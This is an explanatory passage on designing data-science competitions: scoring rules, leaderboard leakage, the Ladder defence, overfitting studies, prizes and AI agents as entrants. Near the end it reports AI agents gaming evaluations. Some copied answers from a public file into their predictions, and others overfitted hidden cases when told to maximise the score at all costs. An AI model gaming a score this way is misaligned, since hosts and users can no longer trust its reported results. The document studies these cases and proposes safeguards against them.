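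The weights on the classes mattered more than the choice between the two measures. Some kinds of object are thousands of times more common than others. Suppose a million objects fall into ten classes, the rarest with only 100 members. A program gives the true class a probability of 0.9, except for objects in the rarest class, where it gives 0.01. Its poor predictions for the rarest class add less than 0.0005 to a log-loss of about 0.105 if every object counts equally, but 0.45 if every class does. Malz and colleagues therefore averaged the log-loss by class, with a weight for each. They left astronomers to choose the weights, which depend on each class's scientific value.

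The team also tried the measures on ten real classifiers, using data from the earlier supernova contest. The same classifiers ranked best and worst on log-loss, the Brier score and the earlier contest's measure. But the classifier that came second on the earlier contest's measure came fifth on log-loss and fourth on the Brier score. This difference is unsurprising because the earlier contest focused on only one type of supernova.

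Mock entries can also test the rule for combining results. The GREAT3 contest, on measuring slight distortions in the shapes of galaxies, had many parts, and teams could enter as many as they liked. The hosts planned to award points for the top five places in each part. *The Third Gravitational Lensing Accuracy Testing (GREAT3) Challenge Handbook* (2013) reports that they simulated 10,000 sets of results. About 60% of the simulated teams entered ten parts or fewer, but a team from this group won only 15% of the time. When the hosts counted only each team's best five parts, the group's share of wins rose to about 40%.

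Mock entries contain only the faults that the host thinks of, so a small trial with real people is also useful. The TrackML hosts ran a simplified version at a workshop in 2017, with 20 particle tracks per collision instead of 10,000. Their accuracy score counted correctly assigned points, though physicists normally count tracks, and the trial satisfied them that it still picked out the best programs. But the score did little to reward finding rare tracks that began far from the centre, and the only program good at this came 100th in the full contest.

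Hosts can catch an arithmetic mistake in a score by testing it on as few as two mock entries. In a 2025 contest for AI agents that manage industrial equipment, 10% of the score was supposed to come from a measure of how well an answer matched the expected meaning. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) found in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that this measure ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. If the hosts had scored two mock entries that differed only in this measure, one with full marks and one with none, they would have seen a gap of 0.1 points instead of the intended 10.

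### How far the winner depends on the weights

The official winner scored 57.00 and the runner-up 56.78. If the measure had been on the right scale, they would have swapped places, and so would third and fourth.

The winner also depended on an ordinary choice of weights. The contest had one track for planning a task and another for carrying it out, weighted 40% and 60%. The runner-up was better at planning and the winner at execution. Given their published scores, the official winner comes first only if execution counts for more than 56.4% of the total. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the faulty measure, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. That percentage depends on which combinations they included. But the 56.4% threshold is enough to cast doubt on the result, because few hosts could explain why execution should count for 60% rather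 than 55%.

A host can do this calculation for any close finish. If the winner stays first under all the weights the experts consider reasonable, the choice of weights does not matter much. If not, the host should keep the original weights but disclose in the published results that the winner depends on them.

A host can also compare entries without choosing weights. One entry "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of entries that no other entry dominates. For any positive weights, the entry with the highest weighted score is on the front, so the host can ignore the rest.

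Anderson-Cook and colleagues applied this to 1,479 valid entries from the 2019 radiological competition. They treat the official score as one weighted average of 19 criteria: correct answers on empty runs, plus detection, identification and location for each of the six sources. Depending on which criteria they used, the front had 110, 119 or 294 entries. This removed at least 80% of entries but left far too many to share a prize. Fronts tend to grow as the host adds criteria, because an entry can stay on the front by being slightly better on one criterion, perhaps by luck.

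A competition therefore still needs a single score for its leaderboard, with minimum standards for anything essential. The front is most useful afterwards, when someone has to choose a program for a particular job. A team searching for plutonium and a team watching for stolen medical isotopes might choose different entries from the same front.

The front can also include good entries that no weighted average would rank first. Suppose three programs are scored on finding sources and on clearing empty runs. One gets 90 and 50, another gets 50 and 90, and the third gets 68 on both. All three are on the front because no program beats another on both tasks. But with any weights that add up to 1, the balanced program scores 68 and at least one of the specialists scores 70 or more. A host who wants the balanced program to win can multiply the two results, which gives it 4,624 against 4,500 for each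 specialist, or rank the entries by their weaker result.

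## Limiting what the leaderboard gives away

An entrant can learn something about the hidden answers from every score on a public leaderboard. Suppose an entrant uploads a file of yes-or-no answers, changes one of them and uploads it again. A higher score means the new answer is right, a lower score means the old one was, and an unchanged score means the case belongs to the private test set. The entrant could repeat this for every case and learn all the public answers without building a model. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) class repeated score reports as a form of indirect leakage in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*.

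This trick can't win the prize, because the private test set decides the final ranking, but a misleading leaderboard still does harm. Entrants may spend weeks on changes that achieve nothing or choose the wrong final entry, and the host may think the problem is closer to being solved than it is.

### Climbing the leaderboard with random answers

An entrant can exploit the scores without testing the answers one at a time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no data and no knowledge of which cases are public. On 1,000 public yes-or-no cases, it could go like this:

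1. Submit 200 files of random answers. Their public scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
2. Keep the files that score above 50%. There will be about 97, with an average score of 51.3%.
3. For each case, take the majority answer among the files kept, and submit the result.

The kept files did well on the public cases by chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. On average, 49.8 of the 97 votes on a public case are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The right answer therefore gets a majority on about 60% of the public cases, which is the final file's public score. The final file scores 50% on the private cases, because a file that was lucky on the public cases is no more likely to be right on the private ones.

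Submitting the best of the 200 random files would have scored only about 54%, so most of the gain comes from combining them. For k random files and n public cases, the gain is roughly

gain = 0.225 × √(k/n)

as long as the gain is small. Four times as many entries double it, and four times as many public cases halve it.

Ordinary leaderboard overfitting accumulates chance gains in score in the same way, but the effect is weaker because each adjustment to a real model changes only a few answers.

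### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The host chooses a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and follows these steps for each entrant:

1. Score the new entry on the public test set, but keep the result hidden.
2. Compare it with the best score shown to this entrant so far.
3. If it is higher by more than the margin, show the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
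4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

| Entry | Real public score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.2 | 80 |
| Second | 80.7 | 80 |
| Third | 79.1 | 80 |
| Fourth | 81.3 | 81 |

The entrant can't tell that the second entry was slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse. This defeats the random attack, because each new best score is harder to beat than the last. Even with no margin, only about six of 200 random files would set a new best, so the attacker would have six lucky files to combine instead of 97.

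The guarantee concerns the gap between the score shown and the true performance of the entrant's best entry so far. With high probability, that gap is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whatever strategy the entrant uses. On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). A hundred times as many entries would make that ten times larger, but would barely change the Ladder's limit. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

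The guarantee is weak for the number of public cases most hosts can provide. For 200 entries and 1,000 public cases, the formula allows an error of about 34 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 100,000 cases it allows about 7 points. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in the paper's simulation of the random attack on 4,000 public cases. Its error stayed within the range expected from chance, while the ordinary leaderboard became steadily more misleading.

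For hosts who don't know what margin to set, Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. The margin is one paired standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. If those two entries disagree on 10% of 1,000 cases, the margin is about 1 percentage point. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real entries from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places in the private ranking and three changed places in the public one, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows only that the Ladder did no damage there.

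The main drawback is that entrants can't see small but real improvements until these add up to more than the margin. The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the host needs ten times as many cases. Blum and Hardt suggest running the Ladder once for each place on the leaderboard instead of once for each entrant, which removes the assumption but makes the feedback more conservative.

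Extra accounts are common, and often innocent. In the 2025 contest for agents that manage industrial equipment, Patel and colleagues found that 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one username, because each member had to enrol separately. Multiple entries were more deliberate on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could withdraw scores they disliked. If 27 versions were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high.

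### How much overfitting happens in practice

The largest study of the question found much less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. If entrants had tuned their work to the public cases, the public scores should have been higher than the private ones.

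They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by the percentage of correct answers. In 29 of these, the average public and private scores were within about 2 points of each other, and the public average was higher about as often as the private one. Even in the largest contests, which had tens of thousands of entries, private scores kept rising along with public ones. The top 10% of entries were the most likely to be overfitted, but in the contests where they showed a noticeable gap, it was only about 1 point.

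A stricter test did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap a random division of the test cases would produce for each entry. In the four contests with the most entries, gaps were often larger than that, especially among the top 10%, while each team's first entry came closest to what chance would predict. Overfitting would produce this pattern. But the calculation ignores that entries built with the same software tend to be lucky or unlucky together, and with 200,000 test cases even a trivial gap is detectable.

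Five contests had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause for each. Three had between 300 and 500 test cases in total. A fourth had about 4,000, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. In the fifth, the public and private cases were not alike. The team suggests 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for guarding against overfitting.

Bönisch and Losaria more recently reported an average change of 5–10% of the range of public scores. This is worse than the earlier figure on its face, but the two aren't directly comparable. Bönisch and Losaria ignored the direction of each change, so chance alone makes their average positive. With 1,000 public and 1,000 private cases, and scores around 80% that span 20 points, chance would produce an average change of about 7% of the range. Their average also includes contests whose public and private data were dissimilar.

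In the M5 sales contest, tuning to the public leaderboard backfired for some teams. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which raised their public scores. But sales did not rise as expected in the private period, and some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the final ranking.

### One entrant's record

Those studies compared scores across thousands of entries, which seldom reveal which of an entrant's decisions caused a gap. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, fills in some of that detail for a single entry, which finished 69th of 690 in a Kaggle contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. The contest had just 103 public images and 206 private ones. Kooklan listed 65 changes made one at a time, and checked whether each had the same effect on both sets:

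| Type of change | Same direction on both sets |
|---|---|
| All changes | 45 of 65 |
| Changes that moved the public score by 0.01 or more | 23 of 29 |
| Changes that moved it by less than 0.003 | 12 of 21 |
| Late corrections | 9 of 20 |

The late corrections did no better than chance and wasted time. Those in the final entry lowered its public error from 0.248 to 0.239 but left its private error almost unchanged, at 0.276.

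The entry's error was also 0.037 higher on the private images than on the public ones, but tuning probably doesn't explain all of that gap. A publicly shared program that Kooklan ran unchanged did 0.034 worse on the private images. Its author might have tuned it too, but the simpler explanation is that the private images were harder.

### Why the worst case is rare

The random attack succeeds because each file can match any pattern of answers, whereas real entries are much more constrained. A better way of training a model usually helps on public and private cases alike, and two good models make many of the same mistakes, so combining them adds little to the public score by luck. Blum and Hardt add that sensible entrants already behave a bit like the Ladder, since they pay attention to a new score only if it is well above their previous best.

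Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, develop models for eight tasks while it received scores on hidden cases. A second agent then summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can't contain the answers to thousands of cases, so most of the improvement must have been real.

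They also tried telling agents only whether each model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. This feedback also allows a stronger guarantee than the original Ladder, because the host can count every possible sequence of replies. With 50 entries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 cases, the final model's public score is within 4.7 points of its true performance, at 95% confidence.

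The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them access to the hidden cases and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data. The third agent could not reproduce these gains from a short summary.

Overfitting is most likely when the public set is small, when entrants make tiny adjustments, or when they care only about the public score. It does the most damage when the private cases also differ from the public ones.

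### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on entries | Limits how many scores each entrant can learn from | Failed uploads use up attempts, and extra accounts get round it |
| Rounded scores | Hides small changes | Rounding coarse enough to work makes many entries look tied |
| Ladder or yes-or-no feedback | Reveals only clear improvements | Entrants can't see small genuine gains |
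| Final phase on fresh cases | Keeps past scores from revealing the final answers | The host needs more labelled cases, and entrants may choose the wrong entry |
| Submission of code | Keeps entrants from reading the test cases | The host pays for computing and has to deal with programs that crash |

The 2019 radiological round allowed 300 counted entries and had roughly 6,700 public runs. If the score had been the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, an entrant could have used 300 random files to gain nearly 5 points over guessing. A cap of 75 entries would have halved that gain, and keeping it below 1 point would have required a cap of 13. Such a strict cap is hard to justify because honest entrants overfit much less than this. A host should therefore use the cap to discourage aimless tuning and rely on the private runs to protect the prize.

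Under a low cap, teams can also lose attempts to clerical mistakes. Patel and colleagues report that their contest allowed each team 50 attempts, and that 53 of the 300 attempts made failed because of packaging or format errors but still counted towards the limit. A host can avoid this by giving entrants a program that checks the format on their own computers, and by not counting files that fail.

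Rounding the scores, which seems the simplest remedy, works only if the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the random attack still works if the rounding error is at most about 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 cases. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point is therefore not enough, and rounding to the nearest 5 would hide most of the differences that entrants care about.

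Patel and colleagues describe a leaderboard that was this coarse by accident, because it used only 11 public scenarios. In the planning track, 20 teams had just eight different scores, and four teams tied for first. In the execution track, public scores had no detectable relationship with scores on the hidden scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few to rank 13 teams, and the hidden ones involved different types of equipment. Overfitting is an unlikely reason, because the average score fell by only 1.4 points. Such a coarse leaderboard doesn't help entrants, even though it reveals little.

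A final phase on fresh cases gives the strongest protection if each entrant has to choose an entry beforehand, but choosing is difficult because the public leaderboard may not show which entry is best. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 account of a Kaggle contest, reports that the entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from an entry that scored only 0.844 in public. The entrant's best public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856, so choosing by public score would have missed that entry. Another program scored 0.856 in public but 0.832 in private.

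Letting entrants choose two entries for final scoring is a fair compromise. If the two are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher private score will be too high by about 0.6 standard errors on average. If the host instead takes the best private score among 200 such entries, as some platforms would, it will be too high by about 2.7 standard errors.

Requiring entrants to submit code stops them from labelling the test cases by hand, and lets the host run each program on cases that didn't exist when the entrant wrote it. But the scores can still leak information about the test labels. A program can answer each case with an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no, and the scores of 200 such programs reveal as much as the scores of 200 random files. The host still has to limit feedback, and should also withhold any error messages or printed output that could reveal the cases.

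Most contests need no more than several thousand public cases, a daily limit on entries and a final ranking based on one or two chosen entries. The Ladder is more useful when the public set is small, although its margin will then be wide.

### When AI agents produce the entries

On 1,000 public cases, 10,000 random files would give a public score of about 96%. A person who has to build and upload each entry runs out of time long before reaching 10,000 attempts, but an AI agent may not, so without a cap on entries the host can no longer rely on human effort for protection.

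*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how fast an automated search can overfit. Researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw its prediction error on those six after each attempt. Over 34 attempts, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, kept back throughout, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

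That looks like the opposite of what Bertran and colleagues found, but their agents received scores on at least 5,000 cases for most tasks, while this agent was in effect tuning to six cases. The size of the set matters for agents for the same reason it does for people.

Some apparent overfitting by agents also comes from unreliable scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that enter past Kaggle contests. In earlier work, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score had raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9–13 percentage points, which suggested that agents were overfitting as they searched. AIRA2 keeps the data split fixed, hides the answers from the agents, and uses one set of cases to guide the search and another to choose the final entry. With this arrangement, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, and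 the team concluded that the earlier problem had come from noisy evaluation rather than memorisation.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also found a gap between the entry an agent chose and the best one it had made. Starting the agent from a simple baseline narrowed the gap most, but lowered the best performance the agent could reach. The experiments were too small to show which remedy works.

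*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study in which a user kept pressing agents to raise their score on a public file that included the answers. The agents that exploited the file mostly copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them. A host can prevent this by keeping the answers on a separate server that returns only the score.

An agent can still make progress under a tight cap on public scores, because it can run as many experiments as it likes on part of the training set. The host can therefore allow only a few public scores a day, or report only whether an entry beat the previous best. Either limit has to apply to the person or organisation behind the agents, since they could otherwise get around it by opening an account for each agent.

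## Attracting entrants from different fields and setting the prizes

Limits on feedback help a host judge entries fairly, but getting better entries depends on who competes. Anderson-Cook and colleagues advise hosts to recruit people from varied technical backgrounds, because a competition can attract experts who would not normally work on the problem.

### Do solvers from distant fields do better?

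The best-known evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for answers to research problems, usually after their own scientists have tried and failed to solve them. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems. 14,659 people read at least one full problem statement, and 993 sent in a solution. The companies declared 49 of the problems solved.

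Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked everyone who had submitted a solution how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. After adjusting for the hours each person had spent and several other differences, the odds of winning rose by 3.3% for each step away from the person's own field, or by about a fifth from one end of the scale to the other.

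This is weak evidence. The standard error was 1.7 percentage points, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the 36 people who had worked in teams. Winners also rated the distance after they had won, which may have biased their answers. The companies' own specialists had usually already failed to solve these problems, so the field's standard methods were unlikely to work on them. A host whose problem no specialist has attempted shouldn't expect outsiders to have the same advantage.

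The study reports a much larger effect for women, whose chance of winning was 23.4% higher. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women scientists are more often excluded from the core of their profession and so approach its problems differently. But only seven of the winners who replied were women. In InnoCentive's full records, 9 of the 113 women who submitted solutions won (8.0%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7%), and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

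Hosts may find it more useful to know that 72.5% of the winners who replied had based their solution at least partly on an existing one, whether their own or someone else's. Outsiders can only build on a solution they know if they recognise the problem as a familiar one, which depends on how the host describes it.

### A biology problem without the biology

*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes an extreme case of this idea. The body builds each antibody gene by joining three short pieces of DNA, one from each of three families, and making random changes. The hosts wanted a program that could identify the pieces used in each of 100,000 genes.

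The organizers told entrants nothing about genes. Each entrant received 100,000 strings of letters and three sets of shorter strings, A, B and C. Every long string consisted of one string from each set, with some letters added, deleted or changed. Entrants had to find the original three.

The contest ran for two weeks on Topcoder, the site that later held the second radiological round, with $6,000 in prizes. Of the 733 people who signed up, 122 submitted programs. None of them was a computational biologist, and only five worked in the life sciences or in research and development. A program based on MegaBLAST, a widely used government tool, got 72% of the pieces right, and thirty of the submitted programs were more accurate. Sixteen beat the 77% achieved by a program one of the hosts had written for this problem, and eight reached 80%, close to the theoretical limit. The fastest accurate programs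 processed a million genes in 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

The result shows that people who know no biology can beat the existing tools once a biologist has restated the problem for them. It is less clear whether their variety was the reason, since nobody gave the same task and prizes to 122 biologists who were equally good at programming. However, independent reviewers found that the entries used ten basic techniques in 89 different combinations, and programs that used more of them tended to score higher. MegaBLAST used four of the ten and the host's own program used three.

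*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* reports similar gains over established methods in three other contests. But hosts are more likely to write up successes than failures, so published cases probably overstate how often this works.

Both nuclear specialists and statisticians placed near the top in the first radiological round. According to Berkeley Lab, an applied nuclear physicist led the winning team, which had spent the previous year on similar programs and had its own measurements from real cities. Statistical sciences teams from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore came second and third. The narrow result suggests that the Los Alamos statisticians nearly made up for the winners' advantage in experience and data, though they probably already knew something about radiation from working at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

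### When more rivals help

Opening a competition to everyone gives each entrant more rivals for the same prizes. Economists have often advised hosts to restrict entry because people may put in less effort when they are less likely to win. But each additional entrant also adds another chance of an unusually good idea.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects with records from Topcoder's regular 75-minute programming contests. Topcoder divided entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people who competed directly with one another. Every room got the same problems, but room sizes varied, mostly because of how many people signed up and how many failed to appear. The study could therefore compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, after adjusting for entrants' skill, using 9,661 observations that covered 645 problems.

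About half the problems belonged to one recognised type, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard solution. The rest combined several types. One of these, about passing and shooting in basketball, needed geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

| Effect of one more rival in the room | Problems of a single type | Problems that combine types |
|---|---|---|
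| Average score | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Winning score | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

For comparison, the average score was 283 and the average winning score was 314. More rivals lowered the typical score on both kinds of problem. On the single-type problems they also lowered the best score, which is the one a host cares about, but on the combined problems the best score rose by 2.2 points. The published standard errors suggest that this rise could be due to chance, but that the difference between the two kinds of problem is less likely to be.

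Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, who worked for little more than an hour, so a host can't use these figures to predict what happens when a three-month competition grows from 50 teams to 500. They do support a rule of thumb. If nobody knows what kind of method will win, the host should let everyone in. If the problem is routine and the host mainly wants careful work, a few strong teams with a good chance of a prize may do better.

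Topcoder divided competitors into rooms of up to 20, partly so that a field of several hundred would not put anyone off and partly to spread the prize money. A data competition could similarly rank students or first-time entrants separately, while scoring everyone on the same cases.

### Making the first entry easy

Most people who look at a competition never enter it. Only 17% of those who signed up for the antibody contest submitted anything, and at InnoCentive only 7% of those who read a full problem statement sent in a solution. Many were probably just curious, but some will have given up because they couldn't open the files or didn't understand the task.

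Richard, Blum and colleagues, in *Practical issues*, call this the entry cost. They say it depends on the clarity of the rules, how specialised the task is, the size of the data and the computing power an entrant needs. The host can reduce most of these costs before launch:

| Obstacle | What the host can supply | What the radiological search supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that experts take for granted | A short explanation, with data | Basic facts about radiation detection, and the energy profile of each source with and without shielding |
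| Unfamiliar files | Plain text and a description of each column | A description of the file formats |
| Large downloads | A limit on total size | No more than 10 GB, compressed |
| A complicated first entry | One short line per case | Run number, type of source and time |
| Starting from nothing | A small program that already works | None mentioned by Anderson-Cook and colleagues |

The energy profiles were probably the most valuable of these, since a data scientist would otherwise have had to work them out from the training runs. The leader of the winning team said a desktop computer was enough for early versions of the team's program, although the team later used part of a supercomputer.

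Hill, Loh and colleagues (2017), in *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development*, show how to prepare a good baseline. They wanted to speed up PLINK, a genetics program of about 98,000 lines of code that looks for links between genes and disease. Few people would read that much code for a ten-day contest, so the hosts extracted the calculation that took most of the time and packaged it as a small program anyone could run. They also replaced PLINK's compact data format with readable text files that contained only numbers. Fifty-six people submitted programs, and the five winners made the calculation 18 to 45 times faster.

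A baseline can also narrow the range of entries, because improving a working program is easier than writing a new one. A host can reduce this risk by supplying two baselines that work in different ways, or one so basic that entrants would want to replace it.

Simplifying a task can also make it less realistic. The calculation that Hill and colleagues isolated accounted for about 80% of PLINK's running time, so even an infinitely fast version could make the whole program at most five times faster. They knew this beforehand and held further contests to speed up the rest. These contests, combined with running many copies in parallel, cut the time for one analysis from 4.8 hours to 29 seconds.

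The radiological search had a similar gap. Entrants uploaded a file of answers, so their programs could study a whole run before deciding where the source was, as Porter and Akakpo's did. A real search vehicle needs an alarm within seconds of passing the source. A host could accept answer files for most of the competition, then ask the finalists for programs that receive the gamma-ray detections one at a time and can't change an earlier answer.

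### When an honest forecast loses

Even with a good scoring rule, a prize for the top entrant can encourage people to submit answers they don't believe. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event has a probability of 0.6, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If all ten report 0.6, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.61 instead, that forecaster wins alone whenever the event happens, and so has a 60% chance.

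Asking more questions helps surprisingly little. When forecasts are scored by squared error, the forecaster who adds 0.01 to every answer still wins alone 42% of the time with 20 such events and 36% of the time with 1,000. This trick would work less well in a real contest, where forecasters differ in skill. But someone who is well behind has nothing to lose by exaggerating, and if enough people do so, one of them may win by luck. The host then gets overconfident forecasts and perhaps the wrong winner.

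The simplest way to stop entrants from exaggerating their predictions is to pay by score instead of rank. If the score is squared error, entrants who want the best average score do best by submitting their honest predictions. But the host has to pay for mediocre entries too, and people can collect more by opening extra accounts.

A lottery lets the host still offer a single prize. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a design that Witkowski and colleagues published in 2023. The host holds a small draw after each event, and the forecaster who wins the most draws takes the prize. A better score gives a slightly better chance in each draw. In the example, each forecaster's chance could start at 10% and move by a tenth of the difference between their squared error and the average of the others'. Reporting 0.61 would then give a chance of 10.079% if the event happened and 9.879%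 if it didn't. The expected chance is 9.999%, slightly below the 10% from reporting honestly.

The lottery's drawback is that its draws add luck. Reliably picking out the best of n forecasters takes a number of events proportional to n log n, while the ordinary method takes a number proportional to log n if everyone is honest. When a contest grows from 10 entrants to 1,000, the lottery therefore needs 300 times as many events and the ordinary method three times as many. Another design adds random noise to the choice of winner. The number of events it needs is also proportional to log n, but it leads people to give forecasts that are only close to what they believe. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either design, and they think one reason is that hosts don't want to pick winners at random.

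Their own method, WOMAC, involves no randomness. It compares each forecast with those of the most accurate other entrants instead of with the result. In their preferred version, the host finds the other entrants who did best across the questions, averages their forecasts for each event and measures how far the entrant's forecast was from that average. Averaging roughly the top 5% of entrants worked best in their data. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, WOMAC protects a forecaster who gave it a 6% chance, whose forecast would score very badly under the usual method.

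WOMAC was tested on two old forecasting contests, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions, the other with 304 people and 58 questions. In both, a person's WOMAC score on some of the questions predicted their ordinary score on other questions better than their ordinary score on the first set did. This is good evidence that WOMAC is less affected by luck than the ordinary score. The case that it encourages honest forecasts is weaker, because old forecasts can't show how people would have behaved under different rules, and the proof covers an ideal contest in which the host knows the true probability of every event.

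WOMAC could also penalise the outsider a host hopes to attract. Suppose one entrant has good reason to put an event at 90%, the leading forecasters average 30%, and the event happens. By the usual measure, the outsider's squared error is 0.01, and that of someone who forecast 30% is 0.49. Under WOMAC, the errors are 0.36 and zero. WOMAC therefore suits contests in which results are largely luck and good forecasters know much the same things, but it is a poor choice for a host looking for an unusual method.

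None of this matters much when the answers are certain and the test set is large, as in the radiological search competition. Entrants there also couldn't exaggerate their probabilities, because they didn't submit any.

### What the prizes should reward

Prize money is often a small part of what a competition costs. Richard and colleagues report that a 2020 contest on running power grids had a budget of about €390,000. Prizes, travel and the conference took €30,000 of that, and the rest went to designing the contest and preparing its data and software.

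Nor does the money pay for entrants' time. In the antibody contest they spent an estimated 2,684 hours, so the $6,000 came to just over $2 an hour. Only about a third of Topcoder's regular contests offered cash, and its managers told Boudreau and colleagues that people performed about equally well without it. Many cared more about their public rating, which some employers looked at. The size of the prize may therefore matter less than what it rewards:

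| Prize | What it encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the winner | Bold attempts to come first | Weaker entrants may give up, and leaders may gamble |
| Graded prizes for several places | Effort from a wider range of people | Less reward for the last improvement at the top |
| First to reach a target | Fast work on a well-defined job | Nobody has a reason to go beyond the target |
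| A separate prize for the method | New or useful ideas that the score misses | Someone has to judge the entries |

Economic theory, as Boudreau and colleagues summarise it, favours a single prize when entrants are equally able and don't mind risk, and several prizes when their abilities differ and they dislike risk. Entrants from many fields will probably differ widely in ability, so graded prizes are usually the better choice. The 2019 radiological round paid ten places, and Hill and colleagues paid five, from $5,000 down to $500. A flatter prize scale also discourages gambling, because an entrant whose risky entry fails loses a prize that a sound one might have won.

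For one routine programming job, Hill and colleagues instead paid $300 to the first person who at least doubled the speed at which the program read its data. For another, they paid $600 to the first person to double the speed, then gave that person's code to everyone and offered up to $1,000 for further gains. People could then build on the best solution so far, but this probably led fewer of them to try a completely different one.

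A method prize is worth offering when the host wants something that the score can't measure. The Flavours of Physics contest offered one, and the hosts of the ventilator contest could have used one to reward the third-placed team, which had not relied on the old controller's rule. The host should name the judges and publish their criteria before launch, or the award will look like an attempt to correct the result.

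The host also has to decide who will own the winning code. Richard and colleagues say that academic hosts tend to ask for an open licence, while companies often take the rights in return for the prize. Open code lets other researchers check the result and reuse the method, but it puts off people who earn a living from a program or want to keep developing it privately. The 2018 radiological round appealed to the laboratories partly because they kept control of their programs.

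A reasonable compromise is to require open code only from entrants who accept a prize, and to say so at the start. Everyone else can still appear in the ranking. The host should also keep some money to put the winning program to use. Hill and colleagues paid their winner another $2,500 to build the new code into PLINK, which they thought would take the winner much less work than anyone else.

### AI agents as entrants

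Hosts can no longer assume that people, rather than AI systems, will do most of the work on an entry. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system had the same limits as the students on time, internet access and submissions.

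Much of the model's strength came from trial and error. On the previous year's olympiad problems, a smaller version scored 291 after training. When it could also write many different solutions, test them and improve the best, it scored 468, enough for a gold medal. A data competition gives an agent the same opportunity, because the agent can test any number of ideas on the training set. Olympiad problems have exact answers and take hours instead of months, so the result doesn't prove that agents would win a typical data competition. But agents have done well enough in past Kaggle contests to earn medals.

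A host could ban AI, but the ban would be hard to enforce on people who work at home for three months. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run faster. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the people who set the 2026 problem, explains that they put no limit on the use of AI and made the task bigger instead. In earlier years the problem-setters had kept the task smaller for fear that teams would run out of time or be misled. This time the service started out on five servers with different roles, and its users were spread over three regions of the world.

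To adjust a data competition's difficulty, the host can give a standard agent the same files and instructions as the entrants, let it work for a day or two, and use its result as the lower bound when choosing test cases. The host could also publish the agent's score so that entrants know what they have to beat, and withhold prizes from entries that score below it.

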